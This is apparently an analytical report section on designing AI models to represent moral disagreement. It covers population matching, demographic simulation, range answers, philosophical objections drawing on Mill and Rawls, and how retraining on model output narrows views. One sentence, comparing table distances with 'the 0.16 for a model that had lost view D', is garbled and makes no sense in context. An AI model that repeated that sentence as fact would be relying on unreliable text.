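*Modular Pluralism*, which can merge the comments of its community models into a range answer, also has a version that tries to match a population. It works in four steps:

- Six small models, each trained on left, center or right-leaning news or social media, write a comment on the question.
- A larger model reads one comment at a time and assigns a probability to each possible answer.
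- The developer gives each community a weight wᵢ, such as a party's share of registered voters.
- The final distribution is the weighted sum of the separate ones, d = Σ wᵢdᵢ.

If the larger model puts 0.9 on "acceptable" after reading one community's comment and 0.3 after reading another's, and the communities have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the combined probability is 0.66. Across survey questions from many countries, this method reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance by 14.9 percent on average. On a set of moral scenarios, it reduced the distance by 16.1 percent relative to the strongest alternative. For those scenarios, however, the target came from a rule rather than a poll. The rule put all the probability on one action when the case was clear and half on each when it was ambiguous. The result therefore shows that the method can reflect uncertainty in ambiguous cases, which is easier than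 reproducing how people divide.

A community model represents its whole community with a single perspective. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to capture disagreement inside groups as well. Its method picks characteristics relevant to the question, such as age, gender and religion, and forms every combination of them. It estimates each group's size by multiplying the population shares of its characteristics. If 20 percent of a country is under 30, half is female and 30 percent is Catholic, young Catholic women get a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3 percent. This assumes that the characteristics are independent, which they often aren't, so a model then removes implausible combinations.

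In the second stage, a model invents a typical member of each group and writes several perspectives that people in the group might hold. In the third, a model predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective. The method averages the distributions within each group and then combines the group averages. It needs census-style statistics but no survey of opinion on the question.

Wu and colleagues tested it on 2,088 survey questions from 131 countries. The table gives Jensen-Shannon distances from the real answers.

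| Model that predicts the answers | Asked directly | *Modular Pluralism* | *Demographic Pluralism*, groups weighted by size | *Demographic Pluralism*, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

The new method cut the distance by 8.4 to 26.4 percent compared with *Modular Pluralism*, including the results on a subset of health and environment questions. The gains came mainly from questions on which no answer had more than 60 percent support. When Wu and colleagues allowed only one perspective per group, the distance on a large subset of the questions rose from 0.211 to 0.314, so much of the benefit comes from representing disagreement within groups. Still, every distance in the table is larger than the 0.16 for a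 model that had lost view D. Wu and colleagues also checked the less popular answers separately, and their method came closest there too.

Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting by size, which is awkward for a design meant to represent groups in proportion to their size. Wu and colleagues found that the model's predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so weighting by size gave more influence to worse estimates. They don't present equal weighting as a rule of fairness.

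A third approach trains the model on the share of people who chose each answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) used 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. When asked about spending on education, 53.8 percent of people called it a top priority, 34.0 percent called it important but not a top priority, 8.2 percent called it a lower priority, and 3.9 percent opposed it. Ordinary training would reward the model for picking the first option. Jo's loss function, −Σ P(v) log Q(v) over the options v, is lowest when the model's probabilities Q equal the people's shares P.

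The average Wasserstein distance on unseen questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13, close to the 0.12 on training questions. Training on one topic usually helped with others, especially related ones, such as politics and trust in institutions. If the same holds for moral opinion, training on surveys of a few hundred moral questions might improve a model's answers to many more.

The training improved the proportions when the model chose among lettered options, but the corpus is made of free-form text, and Jo found no discernible change in the model's free-form answers, including on the death penalty. A second experiment, on short open answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did change the model's writing. The model matched people's answers somewhat better, but it also cut stories short and told jokes without punchlines. Both experiments used a single model with 1 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues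 tried an earlier method of training on opinion shares with four larger models, and the results varied widely. It was the best method for Mistral-7B, with a distance of 0.217, but for Qwen2.5-7B the distance was 0.539, worse than simply asking the model.

Ziaei's results are another reason for caution. When she trained the 70-billion-parameter model on survey answers with a preference method, its predictions became more accurate and their average distance from the human distributions fell, but their spread shrank from 0.64 of the human figure to 0.50. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less likely outputs more common, restored almost none of the lost spread. In a smaller model, even a reward based on the distribution cut the spread to 0.21. Her results may differ from Jo's because she mostly rewarded the model for predicting individuals, whereas Jo used the shares as the target.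 But they also used different models, surveys and measures, so the comparison can't show whether this is the reason.

*Modular Pluralism*, *Demographic Pluralism* and Jo's survey training all produce probabilities over fixed options. To produce varied moral writing, an assistant would still have to pick a view at random according to those probabilities and argue for it well. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that a model should state probabilities about the world in its output, because the probabilities it assigns to words mix up what is true, what people tend to write, and what makes a good reply. By that argument, it would be better to have the model state what share of people hold each view, have a program pick a view at random in those proportions, and then ask the model to argue for it.

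### Choosing the population

Matching how people divide requires specifying which people. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which has no obvious target population. The choice makes a large difference. In the survey data they used, the Jensen-Shannon distance between American and Japanese answers was 0.26, about as large as the errors remaining in Wu and colleagues' best results. Russo and colleagues matched their models to commenters on one English-language forum, who are comfortable discussing private quarrels in public.

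An assistant could match how people judge in the asker's country. Its answers as a whole would then reflect who uses it. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 5 percent of people in the first and 40 percent in the second hold view D, so 22.5 percent hold it overall. If 900 of a thousand questions come from the first country, the assistant will defend D in only 85 of its thousand answers.

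Some populations are also much harder to match. In Ziaei's most accurate model, predicted answers had 70 to 87 percent of the real spread for Western, industrialized countries but only 11 percent for Nigeria. *Modular Pluralism* improved the match by 25.8 percent for the United States and 9.3 percent for Nigeria, which is unsurprising because its community models had learned from American news and Reddit. Adding a model trained on African cultural texts reduced the mismatch for African countries by a further 6.7 percent, and adding one trained on Asian texts reduced it for Asian countries by a further 5.2 percent. Collecting relevant cultural texts for training can therefore narrow the gaps.

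Matching a population also means matching its opinions at a particular time. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with a survey from 2019, and they point out that nobody knows which period's opinions such models represent. A developer who matches an old survey preserves its proportions of opinion even if people have since changed their minds. Naming the population and the year would at least let critics see the choice and object to it.

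### Harmful majorities, random advice and missing surveys

Matching a population reproduces its prejudices. If 40 percent of a population approves of beating children, an assistant that matched it would defend the practice in four answers out of ten. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest drawing answers only from a window of reasonable views. This would work, but it changes the proportions. If the other three views have 30, 20 and 10 percent support, excluding approval of beating raises their shares of the answers to 50, 33 and 17 percent. It also requires a list of acceptable views, which matching had seemed to avoid. Small, hateful communities could also ask for a model of their own, a risk that *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges.

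A more personal objection is that the design gives people moral advice by lottery. One in twenty people who asked about meat would hear that eating it is wrong even for those with little else to eat, and might hear the opposite if they asked again. Wagner and Abend show why a good answer for one person differs from a good match to a distribution. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the best guess is always heads, and guessing heads only 60 percent of the time lowers accuracy from 60 to 52 percent. Someone with a decision to make wants the best-supported answer and has no reason to want a random one.

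A defender could reply that people who consult one friend also get one view out of many. The comparison is imperfect because people know their friends and can allow for their opinions, whereas a reader may mistake the assistant's answer for a considered judgment. The assistant could avoid misleading readers by saying that its answer is one view among several and how many people share it. Russo and colleagues concede that their measure assumes repeated questions, while most users see a single reply, and they suggest a range answer as a promising alternative when there is only one reply. The lottery is easier to defend when nobody relies on the result as advice, such as when a developer generates moral essays as training data.

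Another objection is that the share of people who hold a view is no evidence that the view is right. An assistant matched to a slaveholding society would mostly defend slavery. The design's supporters can accept this, because their claim is that it preserves arguments people and later models can use to judge. In that society, a proportional assistant would still have argued for abolition in a minority of its answers, while one that gave only the majority's verdict would have left abolition out. But matching the population has a drawback once a question is settled. If 3 percent of people still defended slavery, the assistant would defend it in 3 percent of its answers, whereas an assistant built to give range answers would simply say slavery is wrong.

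Matching a population's judgments is difficult in practice because no survey exists for most moral questions. People ask about a particular sister and a particular wedding, but pollsters don't. *Demographic Pluralism* tries to estimate the missing shares of opinion, Jo's training is meant to carry them over from related questions, and Dynamic Moral Profiling requires only data on which values people raise on a topic. None of these methods has been tested by predicting how people divide on new, detailed moral dilemmas and then asking them. Wu and colleagues warn that their estimates come from fictitious people and should not replace surveys or consultation with those affected.

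## The objection that a range becomes a fixed list of acceptable views

Somebody has to list the views before an assistant can present a range of them or match how a population divides among them. Critics expect this list to become canonical, so that people and later models treat it as complete. The objection is strongest against range answers, because they show the list to every reader.

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) argue briefly in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that Overton pluralism "treats plurality as a problem of listing". They see three weaknesses in this approach. It is hard to say where the reasonable views end, and for whom they are reasonable. A list also goes out of date as views emerge and recede, and it hides the social arrangements that lead people to hold those views. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiments.

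The wider objection contains at least five arguments. They rest on different premises, so a good reply to one can leave the others standing.

### Being on the list makes a view respectable

Readers who trust an assistant to give them the reasonable views on a question will probably infer that any view it omits is unreasonable. If a million people ask about eating meat and the answer always includes only views A, B and C, they may conclude that no sensible person holds view D, although the assistant never said so.

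The definition from Sorensen and colleagues invites this inference because it places each view either in the set of reasonable answers or outside it. The political idea they borrowed has more grades, which *POW* lists as unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible and policy. A list that only includes or excludes views can't show that a view is radical but worth hearing.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave a reason why a fixed list of acceptable views could matter even where nobody bans the others. He thought legal penalties for opinion in the England of his day did most of their harm by strengthening social stigma. Stigma, he wrote, "kills no one, roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them". People with an unpopular view share it only in small circles, and the public never hears anyone argue for it properly. Being left off an assistant's list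 is milder than the stigma Mill had in mind, which could leave people unable to earn a living.

Defenders reply that a range should be compared with a single verdict. Fu and colleagues present range answers as the alternative to "a single canonical response", and an assistant that tells everyone meat is fine has left out B, C and D. People also keep informal lists, as editors and teachers do when they decide which positions deserve a column or a place on the syllabus. In *What's wrong with pluralism*, Coyne complains that education promotes this habit of laying out positions and comparing them, which is long familiar from encyclopedias.

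The defenders are right that a range answer leaves out fewer views than a single verdict. But readers can recognize a single verdict as one opinion and look for others, whereas a range answer suggests there is nothing left to find. The lists of acceptable views that people form informally also differ from each other. Mill observed that "the world" means, to each person, the part of it they meet, such as their party, church or class. He added that the same causes that made a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. A London Churchman and a Peking Buddhist would leave different views off their lists, so a view missing from one could survive on the other, but a widely used assistant might give both men the same list.

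The objection's weak point is its premise that readers treat an omission as a judgment. Neither Ratto and colleagues nor Coyne tested this psychological claim.

### Equal billing hides how many people hold a view, and how strongly

If an answer gives each position in a moral disagreement one paragraph, readers don't learn how many people hold each position or how much it matters to them.

Stating the percentages would fix the first problem but could worsen the second. Suppose the 60 percent who hold view A rarely think about meat, while the 5 percent who hold D have arranged their lives around that view. Readers who see the figures may dismiss D as a fringe opinion without learning that its holders care the most.

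A list of positions also has no natural place for people who can't decide. *Who Gets the Kidney* (2025), which compared people and language models on moral choices about allocation, found that the models were too deterministic and lacked indecision. A model that writes range answers could likewise turn a hesitant leaning into a firm position.

Mill's arguments usually support critics of lists, but one of them helps the defenders. He argued that if everyone but one person agreed, they would have no more right to silence that person than that person would have to silence them. Mill was writing about silencing, not about how much space a view gets, but his reasoning suggests that whether a view deserves a hearing doesn't depend on its popularity. Someone deciding whether to eat meat may learn more from four arguments of equal length than from a poll.

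Defenders could also easily use a survey to ask how much participants care, which the votes in OvertonBench don't record. This is therefore an argument against lists without that information, and a developer with good survey data could largely answer it.

### One voice restates every view

Mill thought it was not enough to hear the other side's arguments from one's own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations attached. He wrote that a person "must be able to hear them from persons who actually believe them". Only a believer will put the case in its most persuasive form, and someone who has never met it in that form doesn't know how to answer it, or whether they can. A range answer puts the assistant in the teacher's place. It describes each view in the same even tone, and nobody who holds the view wrote the description. By Mill's standard, someone who reads four such summaries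 doesn't really know any of the four views.

Researchers have measured how well models speak for others, mostly by asking them to answer as members of social groups. For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They collected open-ended answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating that group. They then told four models to answer from the perspective of each identity, took 100 answers per question, and used six measures of wording and meaning to test whether the models' answers were more like the members' or the outsiders'.

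Wang and colleagues asked four models what it is like to be a member of each group and compared the answers on six measures, giving 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. The researchers suggest that authors rarely state their own identity in the text models learn from, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. The effect did not appear on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

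The models also flattened the groups, meaning their answers varied less than the members' own, for nearly every group on nearly every measure of diversity. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three across 100 attempts. On life as a non-binary person, the models repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while participants described misconceptions about pronouns and differed over which ones they used. One of the four models was trained on data without moralizing answers, and it flattened groups too, so safety training can't be the whole cause. Turning up the randomness didn't help much, because GPT-4 started writing nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

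Wang and colleagues ran these models in the summer of 2023. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested two later models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. For each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey (500 from each of 28 countries), they described the person's attributes to the models and had them answer 15 attitude questions as that person.

| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
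|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in answers that the profile accounts for (total human variation = 1) | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Number of effective dimensions in the answers | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
| Correlation with the expected answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the real person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

A person's profile accounts for about a fifth of the variation in people's answers, and the rest is individual. The models answered as if the profile determined far more. Their answers were closer than real people's to the typical answer for a profile, but revealed little about the particular person. Asking the models again did not restore the individual differences, because the variation between runs was only 12 percent as large as the individual variation among people. The models also relied on a few items in each profile, especially personal values, and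 tended to rely most on the item closest in meaning to the question.

Both studies asked models to impersonate people, which a model giving a range answer doesn't do. The most typical version of view C may be enough for someone who wants the usual case for it, but it is inadequate when people hold C for different reasons, such as animal suffering, the climate or a religious duty. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimate how common the main opinion is within a subgroup, and sometimes leave out minority opinions completely. An entry for C with both faults would include only the most common reason.

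A range answer could also state a view correctly and give the wrong motives for it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models can agree with people's moral judgments without agreeing on the motives associated with them. Its analyses were not preregistered, and they can't show whether the motives led to the judgments. Still, the result is a reason to check the motives a range answer gives as well as its conclusions.

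Mill himself supplies the best reply. Where an important truth has no opponents, he thought it "indispensable to imagine them" and to give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent. He also wanted teachers to find a way to make the difficulties of a question feel as real as if an eager opponent were pressing them. An assistant can do this for a reader who knows nobody with the opposing view. It may also help unpopular opinions by presenting every view in the same even tone. Mill noted that such opinions get a hearing only through "studied moderation of language", while defenders of the prevailing opinion can be as abusive as they like.

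But Mill offered the devil's advocate as a substitute for missing opponents, and view D has living defenders whom an assistant could quote. This argument has the most evidence of the five, though most of that evidence concerns groups of people rather than moral positions.

### A threshold of support keeps out views that start small

Every new moral view begins with few holders. One way Sorensen and colleagues suggest to filter out unreasonable answers is to require a minimum level of support, which would exclude a new view until enough people held it. If people learned about moral views mainly from AI assistants, a new view might never gain that support.

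Mill's account of early Christianity makes a demanding test, because the judge was about as good as one could hope for. Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and moral philosopher, authorized the persecution of Christians. Mill called him the gentlest of rulers and believed that he acted from a sense of duty. The definition of a reasonable answer that Sorensen and colleagues use has two ways in, evidence and support, and lets a developer add restrictions such as safety. An assistant built on the emperor's judgment would have excluded Christianity on all three counts:

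- **Support.** It began as what Mill calls an obscure sect, so it had no significant swath of the population behind it.
- **Evidence.** The emperor found the story of a crucified God impossible to believe.
- **Safety.** He thought that shared belief in the old gods held society together, and that the new religion would dissolve it.

Christianity later became the religion of the Roman Empire. A judge who applied each test in good faith would have left out one of the most influential moral doctrines in history.

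The same history shows that a view can survive being left out. Christianity spread despite Roman persecution, which was far worse than omission from a list. Mill attributes this to the persecutions being short and occasional, with long intervals in which Christians could preach almost undisturbed. By contrast, he says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was suppressed each time. On this account, small views grow when they have some other way to reach people. A threshold in an assistant would do serious damage only if assistants displaced those other ways, or if their text crowded such views out of the moral corpus.

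Mill also chose cases that supported his argument. Many small sects have vanished without anyone wishing they had lasted, and an answer that included all their views would be unreadable. Some filter is necessary, and the disagreement is about whether it should select views by how many people hold them.

Defenders can reply that the definition doesn't have to produce a fixed list. A view with suggestive evidence qualifies however few people hold it, although someone still has to find the evidence suggestive, which Marcus Aurelius did not. Wu and Bodhwani suggest another option, which is to let the reference set vary from one group to another. Suppose 2,000 people in a country of 10 million (0.02 percent) hold a new view, and 1,500 of them live in a community of 10,000. The view would fail any plausible national threshold but pass a local one, with 15 percent support.

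This argument favors distributional pluralism, which needs no threshold and would defend the new view in about one answer out of 5,000. The single verdict would also leave the new view out, so the argument gives no reason to prefer it.

### A list fixes the question as well as the answers

Anyone listing the answers to a question must first settle what the question is. All four views on meat respond to "Is it wrong to eat meat?", which is about what a person eats. Someone who thinks the important issue is which farms the law should permit wants to discuss a different question rather than add a fifth answer, and the list gives them no way to say so.

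Coyne recalls that he and some colleagues in computer-aided design believed they had a radical challenge to the field's assumptions about knowledge and method. Others took it as "yet another opinion", and it made little difference to how they worked. This is one participant's account, and Coyne admits to some conceit in it, but it shows how people can neutralize a challenge to a whole framework by adding it to the list of positions within that framework.

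Mill wrote that when a doctrine stops gaining ground, it takes its place among the "admitted sects or divisions of opinion". People then inherit it instead of adopting it, conversions become rare, and its holders stop arguing with outsiders. A polished range answer might present a moral question this way, as a set of established positions. However, Mill attributed these changes to the end of controversy, and nobody has shown that lists end controversy. He also thought that conflicting doctrines most often each hold part of the truth, and a list of separate entries does little to help readers combine those parts.

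Defenders can fairly reply that the user chose the question and that a single verdict accepts it just as completely. A range can at least include the view that the question should be rejected. Coyne's story suggests that including this view only partly answers the objection, since his colleagues' challenge was included. A conversation may do better than any single answer because the reader can change the question partway through.

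### Which arguments depend on retraining

Giving every view equal space and describing them all in the same voice can harm a reader in a single conversation, even if no developer ever trains a model on the answer. The reader may misjudge how many people hold D or learn an oversimplified version of C. Retraining on such answers would add to the harm, because the summaries would reduce the share of the moral corpus written by believers themselves.

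The argument about thresholds is nearly the reverse. A reader who never hears of a view with a few hundred holders loses little, and probably wouldn't have heard of it from friends either. The argument's force comes from repetition, because people who don't encounter the view don't write about it, and the next model then has less to learn from.

Respectability and the fixed question are intermediate cases. Either could mislead a single reader, but a list becomes canonical only when many people see the same one, or when later models learn the standard questions and answers from it. Widespread use could make a list canonical even if developers kept every range answer out of their training data.

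### Roles in place of a list

Ratto and colleagues propose tying views to social roles. They draw on the sociologist George Herbert Mead, who held that people act on an internalized sense of what others in various positions expect. A role, as they use the word, comes with obligations, sources of evidence, limits to its authority, relations to other roles, and conditions under which it should defer or escalate. These features distinguish it from a persona or a demographic profile.

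Their example is a patient whose chronic pain is getting worse. The next specialist appointment is six weeks away, the patient can't afford more time off work, and they ask an assistant whether to wait. A list would offer one answer based on medical caution, another on money and a third on the shortage of appointments. In the proposed system, a clinical role, a patient-advocacy role and an institutional role must each make a recommendation, give reasons and respond to the others. An explicit rule then combines the recommendations, for example by giving clinical risk priority when there are signs of possible harm. The assistant might advise the patient to ask the clinic for a reassessment through its existing triage process, and suggest ways to miss less work.

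This design deals well with the complaint that a list leaves its entries unconnected, but it suits moral disagreement less well. Two doctors with identical duties can disagree about eating meat, and view D doesn't belong to any profession or institution. The system also ends with one coordinated recommendation, which brings it closer to a single verdict, although users can inspect how it got there. Someone must still choose the roles, which Ratto and colleagues call a governance decision. A model that portrays non-binary people as too alike might also do this to clinicians, but nobody has yet tested that in this design.

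Ratto and colleagues criticize listing views, but they also would not treat harmful or oppressive perspectives as equal participants. They want the system to disclose what it has excluded and why.

### Rawls's defense of a boundary

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for such a boundary. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he held that free institutions normally produce many conflicting but reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* sets out his explanation, which he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complex, concepts are vague, and people weigh the same considerations differently, partly because they have lived different lives. Sensible people can therefore disagree permanently without being irrational or acting in bad faith.

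Some views still fall outside the range. Rawls held that reasonable people offer each other fair terms of cooperation that they think others could accept as free and equal citizens, and that they keep to those terms if others do. He called this requirement reciprocity, and slavery violates it no matter how many people approve.

Rawls's test can therefore exclude a view that most people hold and admit one that few people hold. If most people in a society defended slavery, the definition that Sorensen and colleagues use could count that defense as reasonable, but Rawls's would not. A new doctrine with a dozen followers who accept fair terms would pass his test but fail a threshold based on the number of supporters. A developer who adopted reciprocity as the test could thus avoid the objection about views that start with few supporters. Rawls also expected the permissible conceptions of justice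 to change over time, since otherwise "the claims of groups or interests arising from social change" might go unheard.

Rawls, however, confined public reason to judges, officials and candidates debating fundamental political questions. He said it did not apply to the "background culture" of civil society, or to media of any kind, where he favored full and open discussion. A private conversation with an assistant about meat seems to belong to that background culture. Rawls shows that a boundary can be legitimate when people make laws for each other, but not that an assistant should enforce one in conversation.

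Philosophers also dispute where he drew the line. Jürgen Habermas and others argue that his idea of a reasonable person already contains too much moral content. Gerald Gaus proposed a wider group, everyone to whom the rules apply, but credited each member with the beliefs they would be justified in holding after a respectable amount of good reasoning. Critics of Gaus doubt that such a varied group could agree on any rules. That is a serious problem for a legislature, but an assistant that only describes moral views can use the wider group because it doesn't need its readers to agree on anything.

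## What each kind of answer leaves in the training data

Whether a list of views becomes canonical depends partly on what later models learn from it. Suppose people have written a thousand essays on eating meat, each defending one view, in the invented proportions from before: 600 for A, 250 for B, 100 for C and 50 for D. A developer trains an assistant on them, the assistant writes the next thousand texts, and a new assistant learns from those. The results below are illustrative arithmetic, since no study has run this loop on moral writing. They assume that:

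- each round's texts completely replace the earlier ones;
- each model learns the shares of the views in its training texts exactly, except where sharpening is added;
- every text counts once, and a text that lists several views splits its count equally among them;
- the assistant keeps the same design in every round.

If the assistant gives single verdicts, view A fills the whole collection after one round, and the collection's entropy (−Σ p log₂ p, in bits) falls to 0. If the assistant matches the population exactly, the shares never change and the entropy stays at 1.49 bits. Four equally common views would give 2 bits.

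Exact matching is fragile, though. Suppose each model sharpens slightly, raising every share to the power 1.1 and rescaling the shares to total 100 percent. After one round the shares are 63.0, 24.1, 8.8 and 4.1 percent, a change that few people would notice. After ten rounds they are about 89.7, 9.3, 0.9 and 0.1 percent, the entropy is 0.53 bits, and A has gone from 12 times as common as D to about 630 times as common. The error compounds because each model sharpens proportions that the last one already sharpened.

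Suppose the assistant writes range answers and its developer sets the threshold at 10 percent, so every answer lists A, B and C and leaves out D. Each listed view gets a third of the mentions. Entropy rises to 1.58 bits, higher than in the human essays, even though D has disappeared and the answers no longer show how common the other three views were. A researcher who tracked only entropy would conclude that moral writing had become more diverse.

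A complete list would keep D and give it a quarter of the mentions. But the models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested left out far more than one view in four, covering only 35 to 41 percent of views on average.

### Variety within texts and between them

Total entropy splits exactly into two parts. The within-document part is the average entropy of the views inside each text, and the between-document part is the remainder.

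| Collection of texts | A, B, C, D (percent) | Total bits | Within documents | Between documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human essays, or exact matching | 60, 25, 10, 5 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.49 |
| Single verdicts | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching with slight sharpening, ten rounds | 89.7, 9.3, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Range answers without D | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Complete range answers | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

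The human essays and the range answers have similar total variety, but it lies mostly between documents in the essays and mostly within each document in the range answers. Even the complete list has no variety between documents, because every text contains the same views.

### Mixing in human writing

Assuming that AI text replaces everything is too pessimistic, because people keep writing. In the next table, half the texts in every round are new human essays in the original proportions.

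| What the AI half contains | A, B, C, D (percent) | Within documents | Between documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdicts | 80, 12.5, 5, 2.5 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Matching with slight sharpening (where it settles) | 63.2, 23.9, 8.8, 4.2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Range answers without D | 46.7, 29.2, 21.7, 2.5 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Complete range answers | 42.5, 25, 17.5, 15 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Fresh human text helps the sharpened design most. The loop pulls the shares toward A, but the human essays pull them back, so the shares stop drifting after a few rounds. D settles at 4.2 percent instead of falling to 0.1 percent.

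A range answer that omits D is no better for it than a single verdict. Either way, D keeps 2.5 percent of the mentions, all of them from people. Complete range answers triple D's original share, which is the strongest point in their favor here, although most of D's mentions would then be entries in a list.

Range answers also leave slightly less variety between documents than single verdicts do. An answer that lists A, B and C overlaps with every human essay for any of those views, whereas a verdict for A overlaps only with the essays for A. The difference depends on counting overlap this way, but it shows that adding views to each answer doesn't necessarily make a collection of texts more varied.

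Half is also a high share for AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of web pages contain AI text. If a quarter of the texts came from assistants that omitted D, D's share would be 3.75 percent. These figures all assume that people keep writing as they did before, whatever they read.

### Where sharpening comes from

The power of 1.1 was an arbitrary choice, so we can compare it with how fast a real model sharpens. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured this in a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. For five rounds, they had the model answer the same 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its own answers. The entropy of its word choices fell by 60 percent over the first four rounds. The worked example sharpens more slowly, losing 24 percent in four rounds.

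Retraining a model on its own output doesn't have to sharpen it. If the model learns from exact samples, the upward and downward adjustments to each probability cancel out on average. Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two common shortcuts that break this condition. The model was trained on each answer twice, which pulled it toward the particular answer it happened to give. It also wrote its answers with top-p sampling, which here kept only the most likely next words, up to a total probability of 95 percent.

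| Training loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling (standard) | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling (one run) | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling (one run) | 100.3% |
| Standard, with half the answers replaced by reference answers | 131.3% |

The third row is a control with the same amount of training as a single pass over all the answers. It shows that repetition itself does damage.

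In the meat example, views A, B and C add up to exactly 95 percent, so a top-p sampler that applied the same cutoff to whole views would never produce D. Real samplers apply the cutoff to words, and a rare view can start with common words, so the loss would usually be less abrupt.

Replacing half the model's answers with the dataset's reference answers reversed the sharpening. Entropy rose by about 31 percent a round, and the model ended up less confident than its accuracy justified. Outside text therefore counteracts sharpening, but it may not restore the original proportions as precisely as the arithmetic above suggests.

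The model's accuracy on a separate test barely moved in the standard loop, from 57.3 to 56.7 percent, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the change. But the experiment used trivia questions, which have right answers, and it measured uncertainty about the next word of an answer rather than the spread of moral views across a thousand essays. It shows that ordinary training choices can sharpen a model quickly, but not how fast moral views would narrow.

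### Losing a view by chance

Even a model that doesn't sharpen can lose a rare view because of finite sampling, as in early model collapse. If 1 percent of a model's texts defend some view, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

Whether a view survives depends more on the number of texts that express it than on its percentage share. In a sample of 1,000 texts, a view with a 1 percent share would appear in about ten, and the chance of missing them all is around 0.004 percent. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) analyzed simple distributions mathematically in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* and found that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word appeared in the original text, so forgetting is slow when samples are large. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to remove vegetarian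 arguments from the web. It is more likely to remove an unusual position on a narrow question, such as what adult children owe a stepparent they barely know, because only a few people may ever have written it down.

Sharpening makes a rare view more likely to be lost by chance. At its original share of 5 percent, view D would be missing from a sample of 100 texts 0.6 percent of the time. After ten rounds of slight sharpening, it would be missing 87 percent of the time.

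Range answers protect the views they list from this kind of loss, since every text mentions them.

Counting how many texts mention a view can still hide a loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing, adding noise to some of the generated ones. At the end, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The noise had pushed other items just over the classifier's boundary into the bag category and scattered the actual bags. In moral writing, texts labeled "view C" could likewise stay common while the characteristic argument for C became rare. Moral views don't have boundaries as clear as a classifier's, so the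 parallel is only suggestive.

### Variety that moves into single answers

In the arithmetic, a developer can trade variety within documents against variety between documents. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that ordinary post-training already makes this trade. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with the chat version, which Meta had trained to be a helpful assistant. Both models answered 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from community forums, five times each.

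The researchers measured how similar a model's five answers were by the share of word stems that each pair had in common.

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between answers, controversial questions | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Similarity between answers, open-ended questions | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Average length, controversial questions | 37 words | 412 words |
| Average length, open-ended questions | 149 words | 552 words |

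Length can't explain all of the similarity, though longer texts on one subject might share more words. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions averaged only 98 words and were even more alike, at 0.45.

The controversial questions could all be answered yes or no, and Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model gave far more answers that presented both sides, and it was more consistent across attempts. In this report's terms, some of the variety between answers had become variety within them.

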